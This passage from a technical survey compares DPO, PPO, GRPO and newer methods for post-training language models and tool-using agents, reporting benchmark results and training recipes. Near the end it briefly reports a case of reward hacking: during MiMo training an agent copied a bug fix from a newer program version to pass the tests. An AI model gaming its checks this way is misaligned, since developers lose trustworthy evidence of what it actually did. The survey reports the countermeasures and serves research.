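Iterative DPO repeats the whole process. In each round, the latest model becomes the reference policy and writes new answers, which a reward model labels. The resulting answers were as safe as PPO's but much less helpful. The choice of pairs also had a large effect. Dropping pairs in which both answers were safe raised the safety rate by 15 points but removed most of the information about helpfulness.

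### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Gao and colleagues measured how PPO can over-optimise a reward model, and DPO has an equivalent problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β and three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC's loss falls to zero once the preferred answer's implicit reward exceeds the rejected answer's by a large enough margin. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with ones written by people.

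For all three losses, the win rate rose with KL divergence from the reference policy, peaked and then fell. Runs with a small β usually peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data, so the decline can't be due to repeating examples. The smallest model started to decline almost immediately. IPO drifted less than the others at the same β, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with it showed little or no decline. These results on a real language task support the theoretical case for IPO, although β means something different in each loss.

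The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to PPO had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about as well. The data therefore show a peak but don't establish the curve's exact shape. GPT-4 judged quality, and its judgements may reward some of the same flaws as the training labels.

Ordinary training statistics did not reveal the decline. Within each model size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly was clearly related to summary quality. DPO's loss is calculated from the answers in the dataset, while quality depends on the answers the policy writes. Developers therefore need to generate and judge answers during training to know when to stop.

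Answer length is one feature the policy can easily exploit. Implicit rewards followed length more closely in smaller models and in models kept close to the reference policy. Adding a length correction to the loss changed the trade-off between quality and KL divergence but did not prevent over-optimisation.

### KTO and SimPO

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) removes the need for pairs. Each answer has its own label, good or bad. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the loss as the average of

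w·(1 − v)

where w is a weight that depends on the label. The term v increases with the implicit reward for a good answer and decreases with it for a bad one. KTO can therefore use simple thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, even if nobody rated two answers to the same prompt.

SimPO keeps DPO's preference pairs but removes the reference policy. It replaces the implicit reward with β times the answer's average log-probability per token, and subtracts a fixed margin from the difference between the preferred and rejected answers' rewards before applying DPO's logistic loss. Averaging per token prevents an answer's score from depending directly on its length. Removing the reference policy saves memory, but it also removes the comparison that limits drift in DPO.

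### The 2024 comparisons with PPO

The 2023 experiments favoured DPO over PPO. Xu and colleagues argued that poor settings had hurt PPO's performance, and compared the two methods on dialogue and programming. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how many things can differ between two training runs.

The dialogue experiment used 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models trained on 170,000 human comparisons, and GPT-4 judged their answers. PPO won 42% of its match-ups with DPO, lost 30% and tied the rest. Against iterative DPO, it won 36% and lost 28%.

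The gap was larger in programming, where test cases determined whether a program was correct. All the models in this table started from the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama. The APPS columns show the share of problems solved with five attempts. For CodeContests, each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted up to ten that had passed the public tests.

| Method | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
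|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| DPO | – | – | – | 0% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

After one pass through the CodeContests data, a model trained with DPO produced mostly meaningless fragments of code. Both the correct and the incorrect programs came from the dataset, so the model was learning from code it might never have written itself. Theory predicts problems for DPO in this situation, but the paper doesn't show which failure was responsible.

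PPO's success depended heavily on its settings. With batches of 64 and no rescaling of advantages, it solved only 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, far fewer than the supervised model or iterative DPO. Rescaling the advantages raised this to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and a reference policy that slowly followed the current one to 44.4%. Model size also mattered, since with 7 billion parameters PPO solved 29.4% of these problems and the supervised model 30.0%.

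The paper concludes that PPO is better than DPO, but most of its comparisons can't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the data. Ordinary DPO learned from a fixed set of answers, while PPO kept generating and scoring new ones. On the APPS problems, iterative DPO used five sampled programs per problem, plus a correct program from the dataset if none of the five worked. PPO got feedback on many more of its own programs, including which ones failed.

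### Separating the loss from the freshness of the data

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a more informative comparison. All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and within each task every method used the same source of prompts and the same reward signal. The reward came from a program that checked final answers for maths tasks and from a learned reward model for general instructions.

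For DPO, they varied how often they copied the latest policy to the model generating the answers. Offline DPO used only answers from the starting model. Online DPO copied the policy at every update, and semi-online DPO copied it every 5, 10 or 100 updates. They paired a random correct answer with a random incorrect one for maths, and the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one for instructions.

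They compared online DPO with a version of GRPO that, like Dr. GRPO, does not divide by answer length or by the standard deviation of the rewards. This version used each batch for only one update, so clipping had no effect.

The table shows results on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, and on two tests where another model judges the answers: AlpacaEval, judged by a 2023 version of GPT-4, and Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4o. The maths scores come from models trained on maths, and the other scores from models trained on general instructions.

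| Method | Updates between refreshes | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | No refreshes | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9% | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | 78.7% | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

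Training on freshly generated answers made much more difference than the choice of loss. Moving from offline to online DPO added 5 points on MATH-500, 30 on AlpacaEval and 12 on Arena-Hard. Online DPO and GRPO differed by 0.6, 8 and 4 points on the same benchmarks, and neither was consistently ahead. On MATH-500, all the methods that used fresh answers scored within the margin of error of one another.

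In maths, refreshing the generator every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing it after every update, so the answers did not have to come from the latest version of the model. This makes training more efficient, because many machines can generate answers in parallel without waiting for each update. The Arena-Hard results suggest that refreshing every 10 updates may be too slow for some tasks, although AlpacaEval shows no such effect.

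This is good evidence that old data caused most of offline DPO's disadvantage in this setting. It is less direct evidence about PPO, because the experiment didn't include a version with a critic. The experiment also covered only one 8-billion-parameter model, and the loss function could matter more for larger models or much longer answers.

### Why fresh answers help

Sampling new answers from the policy during training corrects errors that a fixed dataset can't reveal. If training makes a bad answer outside the dataset more likely, the policy will soon produce it, and the reward model or checker can score it. The answer then becomes the rejected half of a new pair. With a fixed dataset, nothing in the loss would push its probability back down.

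The result is still puzzling in theory, because Swamy and colleagues proved that DPO and reward-based training return the same policy under ideal conditions, and sampling from a model adds no new human judgements. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, they favour the explanation that judging an answer is often easier than writing one. A fairly simple reward model can then learn from the comparisons, and online training only has to search policies that score well under some simple reward. Offline DPO has to find a good policy directly, in a much larger set.

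Fresh data does not always prevent displacement. The models in the refusal experiment wrote their own training answers, but displacement still occurred because most pairs contained two similar refusals. Pairing the best answer with the worst, as Lanchantin and colleagues did, probably reduces this risk.

The quality of the reward signal is harder to assess. The table shows what differed in each comparison.

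| Comparison | Loss | Freshness of answers | Source of labels or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO and offline DPO, dialogue (Xu) | Different | Different | Reward model or people |
| PPO and iterative DPO, dialogue (Xu) | Different | Different | Reward model for both |
| Online and offline DPO (Lanchantin) | Same | Different | Same |
| Online DPO and GRPO (Lanchantin) | Different | Same | Same |

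None of these comparisons varied only the quality of the reward signal, so they can't show how much it contributes to the gap between DPO and PPO. A reliable signal is not enough by itself, since iterative DPO did worse than the supervised model in the programming experiments, even though test cases gave nearly perfect labels. Online methods also depend more on the reward model, because they keep producing answers unlike those it was trained on.

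### Where DPO does as well or better

Online and semi-online DPO matched GRPO in maths and beat it on AlpacaEval. In the safety experiments with Llama 2, iterative DPO gave safe answers slightly more often than PPO, but its answers were less helpful. Shi and colleagues showed that, in theory, DPO can also do better when the policy can represent the best behaviour but the reward model can't represent the true reward.

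In experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, offline DPO achieved about half the improvement of online DPO without generating any answers during training. It gained 6 points on MATH-500 and 26 on AlpacaEval, compared with 11 and 56 for online DPO. Online DPO has to generate new answers and needs something to label them, so the resources it uses are closer to GRPO's than to offline DPO's.

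## Language-model agents: which method is used at which stage

Several published recipes use both DPO and reinforcement learning on the same model. Supervised fine-tuning comes first, then DPO if the recipe includes it, then reinforcement learning with PPO or GRPO. Agents that call tools, browse the web or edit code go through similar stages, but each method needs some changes because the rollouts are much longer and the model writes only part of the text in them.

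### Published recipes

In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI published Tülu 3, an influential recipe that used supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then PPO with verifiable rewards. The institute's next models followed the same order, with a lower learning rate at each successive stage. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the best learning rates for the 32-billion-parameter version were 4 millionths in supervised fine-tuning and 2 millionths in DPO. Reinforcement learning on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions used 0.3 to 0.4 millionths.

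Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, kept this order and explained what DPO adds. More supervised training on answers from another model, Qwen3 32B, made their reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, worse. They therefore paired answers from Qwen3 32B with answers from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. DPO on these pairs, with 200,000 prompts in total, improved the model. It could still learn from the contrast between two answers when imitating the better one no longer helped. The larger model's answer always counted as the preferred one, so nobody had to compare the answers.

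Ettinger and colleagues also report that DPO prepared the model for reinforcement learning. One likely reason is that GRPO provides no training signal when every answer in a group fails. If DPO raised the success rate on a hard question from 1% to 10%, the share of 16-answer groups with at least one success would rise from 15% to 81%.

Olmo 3's last training stage used GRPO with several changes taken from DAPO and Dr. GRPO, including a higher upper clipping limit and no KL penalty. It used about 105,000 prompts in maths, programming, instruction following and general chat. Programs checked the answers to the first three kinds of prompt, and another language model scored the chat answers from 0 to 1. All of post-training took about 9 of the 56 days needed to produce the first 32-billion-parameter Think model.

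Some recipes from 2026 leave out DPO. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from Xiaomi on two open models, describes a short supervised stage followed directly by large-scale reinforcement learning. At each step, the model makes 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, or about 25,000 attempts averaging at least 110,000 tokens. Advantages come from comparing attempts at the same task, as in GRPO. Reinforcement learning for the larger model cost $2.6 million and raised its score on DeepSWE, a software-engineering test, from 58.4 to 72.6.

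*Marco DeepResearch* (2026) describes a web-research agent that was also trained with supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO. NVIDIA's *Training Approaches* describes a large supervised stage followed by reinforcement learning for Nemotron 3 models, but doesn't name the algorithm. As practical advice rather than an experimental finding, it recommends DPO for safety, tone and style but describes it as less effective for agents, because training on fixed preference pairs can't reveal new strategies or optimise the outcome of a long task.

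These recipes are too few to show that DPO is disappearing. *WildTrace* (2026), published in the same month as the Xiaomi report, still lists supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three main parts of a modern recipe.

The leading closed laboratories don't publish comparable recipes for their current models. OpenAI described its PPO training for InstructGPT in 2022, but the public can't tell which algorithms OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now use at each stage, in what order, or with what data and rewards. The published recipes may not be typical of the strongest models.

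### Leaving tool outputs out of the loss

Shen and colleagues describe agent training as changing what a rollout contains while keeping GRPO's update rule the same. In each turn, the model writes some reasoning and a tool call, then receives the tool's output. This repeats until the task ends. The tool outputs become part of the next state, but they aren't the model's actions.

Tool outputs come from the environment, whose probabilities drop out of the policy gradient, so the loss should exclude tool outputs. A language model can assign a probability to any text, including text it didn't write, so training programs have to make this exclusion explicit. They use a mask that multiplies each token's loss by 1 if the model wrote the token and by 0 otherwise.

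Suppose an agent writes a 40-token search query, receives 500 tokens of results and writes a 60-token answer. The loss should cover only the 100 tokens the agent wrote. Without a mask to exclude the search results, they would make up five sixths of the tokens in the loss, and a successful rollout would train the model to write search results itself. The model still reads the masked results when it chooses its next action.

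Supervised fine-tuning needs the same mask, and *Marco DeepResearch* masks both instructions and tool responses. In DPO, the mask follows from the ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference policy's. After the same actions, a tool's output is equally likely under either policy, so the tool's probabilities cancel and only those of the model's tokens remain.

### Slow rollouts and old data

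Generating a maths answer requires only the language model, but an agent also has to wait for its tools. *ProRL Agent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes rollouts with dozens of turns and tens of thousands of tokens. The agent can't choose its next action until the previous tool call has finished, and running a full set of tests at the end may take several minutes. When many agents run at once, waiting for tools can take longer than running the language model.

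Zhang and colleagues run rollouts as a separate service, so that they can collect data and compute gradients on different machines. Even in the heavily optimised training of the larger MiMo model, rollouts used 43.8% of the compute, about the same as the gradient updates. Grading used the remaining 12.7%.

Waiting for the slowest rollout would leave many processors idle, so large systems often train asynchronously, updating the policy while some rollouts are still running. *MiMo-V2.6* describes pausing unfinished rollouts when a batch is full and resuming them after the update. The coding experiments in *Li²SAO* (2026) allow up to 300 turns or an hour per rollout and load new weights between an agent's steps. One rollout can therefore contain actions from several versions of the policy.

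These older actions can make training unstable. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GRPO with a raised upper clipping limit collapsed after about 160 steps. A different rule for calculating the probability ratios kept training stable. This fits the earlier finding that the policy from which a program measures change can matter as much as the clipping limit.

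The text that the model reads can also differ between rollout and training. To save space, an agent may act on a shortened or summarised history, while the training program recalculates token probabilities from the full history. *RTPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured the resulting mismatch. On maths tasks, GRPO's training program initially gave each token a geometric mean of 0.89 times its rollout probability, which multiplies to about 0.000009 over 100 tokens. The remedy is to store the exact text that the model received at each turn and reuse it in training.

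### Credit for trajectories, turns and tokens

An agent may get only one reward after 30 turns, and that reward doesn't show which turns helped. GRPO gives every token in the rollout, or trajectory, the same advantage. Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time, but in one rollout an early mistake cuts its chance of success to 10%. Its next action raises the chance to 30%, but the rollout still fails. If GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, every token gets an advantage of about −0.6, including the tokens of that second action, whose true advantage is +0.2.

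Li and colleagues split the −0.6 into three parts: −0.5 from the state the agent was already in, +0.2 from the action, and −0.3 from what happened afterwards. The first part depends only on the state, so like a baseline it cancels out of the average policy gradient, although Li and colleagues describe it as a source of bias. It still adds a lot of noise, which would take a long time to average out because agent rollouts are slow.

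PPO can instead estimate a separate advantage for every token, but as with long answers, GAE with λ = 0.95 gives the final reward almost no weight in the advantages of early tokens. If GAE counts turns rather than tokens, a reward ten turns later still has a weight of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. Giving each turn one advantage, shared by all its tokens, is therefore a useful compromise.

A system can also reward individual turns. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model that reads the user's reply or the tool's output after each action and scores the action +1, 0 or −1. If a user writes that the agent should have checked a file first, the judge can also turn this into a hint. The policy then learns to write what it would have written if it had seen the hint. These signals arrive much sooner than a final reward, but their reliability depends on the judge.

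### SAPO: a critic inside the policy

Liang, Feng and colleagues (2026) designed single-rollout autoregressive policy optimisation (*SAPO*) to provide turn-level credit without the memory needed for a separate critic. It uses one language model as both policy and critic, and needs only one rollout per task.

SAPO reserves two vocabulary entries that the model never writes. The difference between their logits, suitably scaled, is the value estimate. The program reads it twice in each turn:

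- Before the response, it estimates V, the expected return from the current state.
- After the response, it estimates Q, the expected return given that response.

GAE calculates one advantage per turn from the rewards and the V estimates. The program standardises these advantages across the batch and gives each token in a response its turn's advantage, but it calculates and clips the probability ratio for each token. GAE doesn't use the Q estimate, but training Q improves V because both use the same two vocabulary entries.

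Liang and colleagues tested SAPO on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table shows average success rates over three runs.

| Model size | Task | GRPO | PPO | SAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | ALFWorld | 72.8% | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| 7 billion | ALFWorld | 77.6% | 95.8% | 96.1% |
| 14 billion | ALFWorld | 83.8% | 97.9% | 98.7% |
| 1.5 billion | WebShop | 56.8% | 65.6% | 66.0% |
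| 7 billion | WebShop | 66.1% | 82.3% | 83.6% |
| 14 billion | WebShop | 77.2% | 84.8% | 84.4% |

SAPO matched PPO while using 15% to 36% less peak memory. On ALFWorld, each training iteration took about 23% less time. Both methods used turn-level advantages in these experiments, so the results show that the policy can also serve as the critic, but they do not show that credit per turn works better than credit per token.

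Using one model as both policy and critic worked well only when the critic's targets were carefully scaled. Rewards went up to 10, and SAPO divided the targets by 10 before training. Without this step, the smallest model's success rate on ALFWorld fell from 94.6% to 80.5%. Liang and colleagues suspect that fitting large values distorts the logits that the model also uses to write text.

The large gap between SAPO and GRPO calls for some caution. For the two smaller models, the overall GRPO scores on ALFWorld are identical to those in *DPEPO* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Both papers probably took them from earlier work, so the GRPO runs may differ from the new SAPO runs in more than the algorithm. Methods without a critic can also assign finer credit. GraphGPO, a group-based method with additional reward signals, scored 78.7% on WebShop with the smallest model, compared with 66.0%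 for SAPO.

### RTPO: starting from the last turn

RTPO, or reverse-turn policy optimisation, compares several actions from the same state instead of training a critic. This resembles TRPO's vine method, which resets a simulator to chosen states. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the task once and save a snapshot of the environment before each turn.
2. Return to the snapshot before the last turn and sample several alternative responses.
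3. Use each response's final reward minus the group's average as its advantage, and update the policy on that turn's tokens only.
4. Move back one turn, sample new responses with the updated policy, and let each continue to the end of the task.
5. Repeat until the first turn.

All the responses in a group start from the same state, so an earlier mistake can't affect the comparison. The current policy also generates every continuation, so none of the data comes from an older policy. The disadvantage is that RTPO has to generate more turns. For a ten-turn task with seven alternatives at each turn, it generates 395 turns, while GRPO with eight full rollouts generates 80. RTPO also needs an environment that it can restore exactly, which rules out many live websites.

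Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to use a calculator and web search, then tested it on eight maths and knowledge benchmarks. The untrained model averaged 37.0%, GRPO 53.7%, the turn-based method SeeUPO 57.7% and RTPO 61.7%. RTPO therefore scored 8 percentage points higher than GRPO. The paper reports this improvement as 21.5%, which is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over the untrained model.

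Much of that difference may come from matching the text in rollout and training. To isolate the effect of credit assignment, the researchers gave every method the full history during rollouts and compared them on four maths benchmarks. RTPO averaged 79.1%, the tree-based method ARPO 78.2% and SeeUPO 76.3%. In the main experiment, which shortened the histories, RTPO had averaged 53.4% on the same benchmarks and SeeUPO 48.8%. Giving the model its full history therefore seems to have raised scores far more than changing the credit-assignment method did.

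The evidence for generating new continuations is weaker. Generating new ones instead of reusing old ones added six correct answers out of 103 on GAIA, a test for general assistants, and seven on each of two web-search tests with 100 and 200 questions. On a fourth test, it lost seven out of 2,096.

### DPO with pairs of whole trajectories

The simplest way to use DPO for agents is to treat a whole trajectory as one answer. Exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO) pairs a successful trajectory with a failed one for the same task. DPO then makes all the actions in the successful trajectory more likely and all those in the failed one less likely.

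Applying DPO to pairs of whole trajectories has the same credit-assignment problem as GRPO, because the loss also lowers the probability of the good actions in a failed trajectory. One trajectory can also be preferred because of luck, for example if a search engine timed out only in the other. DPO's derivation assumes that the policy controls the probability of the whole answer, which is no longer true when a tool can respond in different ways to the same call.

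ETO's results vary widely between tasks. *DPEPO* reports that a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 72.3% on ALFWorld with ETO and 77.5% with GRPO. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school science tasks, the model scored 43.7% with ETO and 35.3% with GRPO. Training on trajectory pairs can therefore be competitive with reinforcement learning, but ETO still needs the agent to attempt whole tasks to collect failures.

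### DPO with pairs of single actions

*Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) instead compares two actions from the same state. It starts with expert trajectories, such as successful tool-use sessions from a stronger model. At each step, the expert's action is preferred, and the rejected action is a mistake that the model being trained would be likely to make there.

1. Train the model to imitate the expert trajectories, and keep a frozen copy as the reference policy.
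2. At each expert state in the next portion of the data, sample four possible next actions from the current model, without carrying them out.
3. Discard actions that aren't valid and those that amount to the expert's choice. Of the rest, take the one the model considers most likely as the rejected action. If none remain, skip this state.
4. Train on the resulting pairs with a DPO loss plus half the usual imitation loss.
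5. Sample new mistakes from the updated model and repeat, for five rounds in total.

Suppose a customer gives a name and postcode, and the expert uses both to look up the account. The model proposes four actions: the same lookup with the details in a different order, an invalid tool call, a search for an order number that the customer never gave, and a question about the customer's email address. The first two are discarded. If the order search has a log-probability of −2 and the email question −4, the order search becomes the rejected action.

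The method's weakness is that it treats every different action as wrong. Asking for an email address might have worked just as well, but training would have discouraged it if it had been the model's most likely alternative.

The DPO loss covers only action tokens, and its β shrinks for long actions:

β_eff = β/√(number of tokens in the longer action)

With the published β of 0.008, this is 0.001 for a 64-token action. The log-probability gap between the two actions would then have to grow by about 3,000 before the pair's weight in the gradient fell from 0.5 to 0.05. The reference policy therefore does little to limit training, so most of the restraint has to come from the imitation loss, the learning rate and the number of steps.

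The same action can also appear in different formats, and DPO might learn to prefer a format instead of a decision. Chen and Yuille therefore show the model several versions of each pair, with different tool names or call formats, but both actions in a version always share the same format. They also add earlier mistakes and recoveries to some histories.

The researchers tested how much each part of the method mattered, using a 2-billion-parameter model on StableToolBench, a set of tool-use tasks. The full method reached 90.9% accuracy. Removing the imitation loss from the preference stage lowered this to 72.5%, and skipping the initial imitation stage lowered it to zero because the model no longer wrote valid actions. Removing the varied formats lowered accuracy by only 3 points on the standard test, but by 9 when the researchers changed details such as tool names and descriptions.

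### Agentic-DPO and GRPO on customer-service tasks

In τ-bench retail, an agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to look up accounts and change orders. Chen and Yuille trained models of three sizes and averaged the success rates over three runs.

| Training | 2 billion | 4 billion | 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 14.5% | 16.5% |
| Imitation | 18.0% | 20.4% | 21.7% |
| Imitation with varied formats | 22.1% | 26.5% | 23.8% |
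| ETO | 28.5% | 32.6% | 20.9% |
| GRPO | 32.1% | 35.4% | 40.0% |
| Agentic-DPO | 35.2% | 38.5% | 41.4% |

With the largest model, Agentic-DPO nearly doubled the success rate of imitation and roughly matched GRPO. Its 1.4-point lead over GRPO is smaller than either method's standard deviation between runs (3.5 points for Agentic-DPO and 2.5 for GRPO). ETO's standard deviation was 11.8 points, so its low average doesn't show that it always does worse than imitation.

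Agentic-DPO also took much less time per gradient step than GRPO, which had to run new conversations. A step took 1.6 times as long as an imitation step with Agentic-DPO and 13.6 times as long with GRPO. These figures don't give the total time, because the methods may need different numbers of steps and someone has to produce the expert trajectories first.

GRPO needs a working environment and a reward, but no expert trajectories. Agentic-DPO needs expert trajectories and trains the model only on the states they contain, so a mistake that no expert made may lead the model to a state it wasn't trained on. With GRPO, the model can reach such states during training and learn from the results.

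This comparison is good evidence that models can learn more from expert data than they do through plain imitation. But it covers only one family of models on one benchmark, so it doesn't show that offline training can generally replace reinforcement learning for agents. The paper also doesn't specify whether the training trajectories came from the same tasks as the test. Overlap could favour a method that learns directly from expert actions, although plain imitation on the same data led to little improvement.

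### Correcting needless tool calls

DPO can also reduce unnecessary tool use. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, found that models often call tools for questions they can answer without them. To identify these questions, they had a model attempt each question 1,024 times without tools. They built preference pairs in which the preferred trajectory reached the correct answer with as few tool calls as possible. DPO on these pairs cut tool use by 82.8% in a 32-billion-parameter model and raised accuracy by 3%.

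Reinforcement learning can make the same habit worse if it rewards only the final answer, because unnecessary calls don't lower the reward. Zeng and colleagues saw the number of turns with tool calls rise by as much as 65% during such training. Including efficiency in the reward cut these calls by 61% to 67% without lowering accuracy, so the problem was the reward, not reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning tends to find new shortcuts, while fixed preference pairs can discourage only those that someone has already noticed. In one MiMo task, the agent had to fix a bug in an old version of a program, but it installed a newer version and copied the fix from it. This passed the tests, so the reward would have encouraged it. The developers restricted network access, removed later changes from the project's history and gave no reward to rollouts in which a grader confirmed cheating.

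### Usual methods by setting

| Setting | Data available | Usual method | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone, style and safety of single answers | Preference pairs | DPO after supervised fine-tuning | Needs no new answers or reward model during training |
| Maths and programming with single answers | Questions with a reliable check | GRPO or a variant, sometimes after DPO | The model can learn from its own successes and failures |
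| Agents in a sandbox with tests or another automatic check | Tasks and many parallel copies of the environment | Supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO or a variant | Training covers states that the agent's own actions lead to |
| Long agent tasks with a late reward | As above, but rollouts are expensive | GRPO with finer credit, or PPO with a critic and turn-level advantages | One advantage for the whole trajectory is very noisy |
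| Agents without a usable training environment | Expert trajectories | Supervised fine-tuning, with action-level DPO as a newer option | Neither method has to carry out new actions |
| A known bad habit, such as needless tool calls | Pairs that differ mainly in that habit | DPO, or a changed reward if reinforcement learning follows | The pairs target the habit directly |
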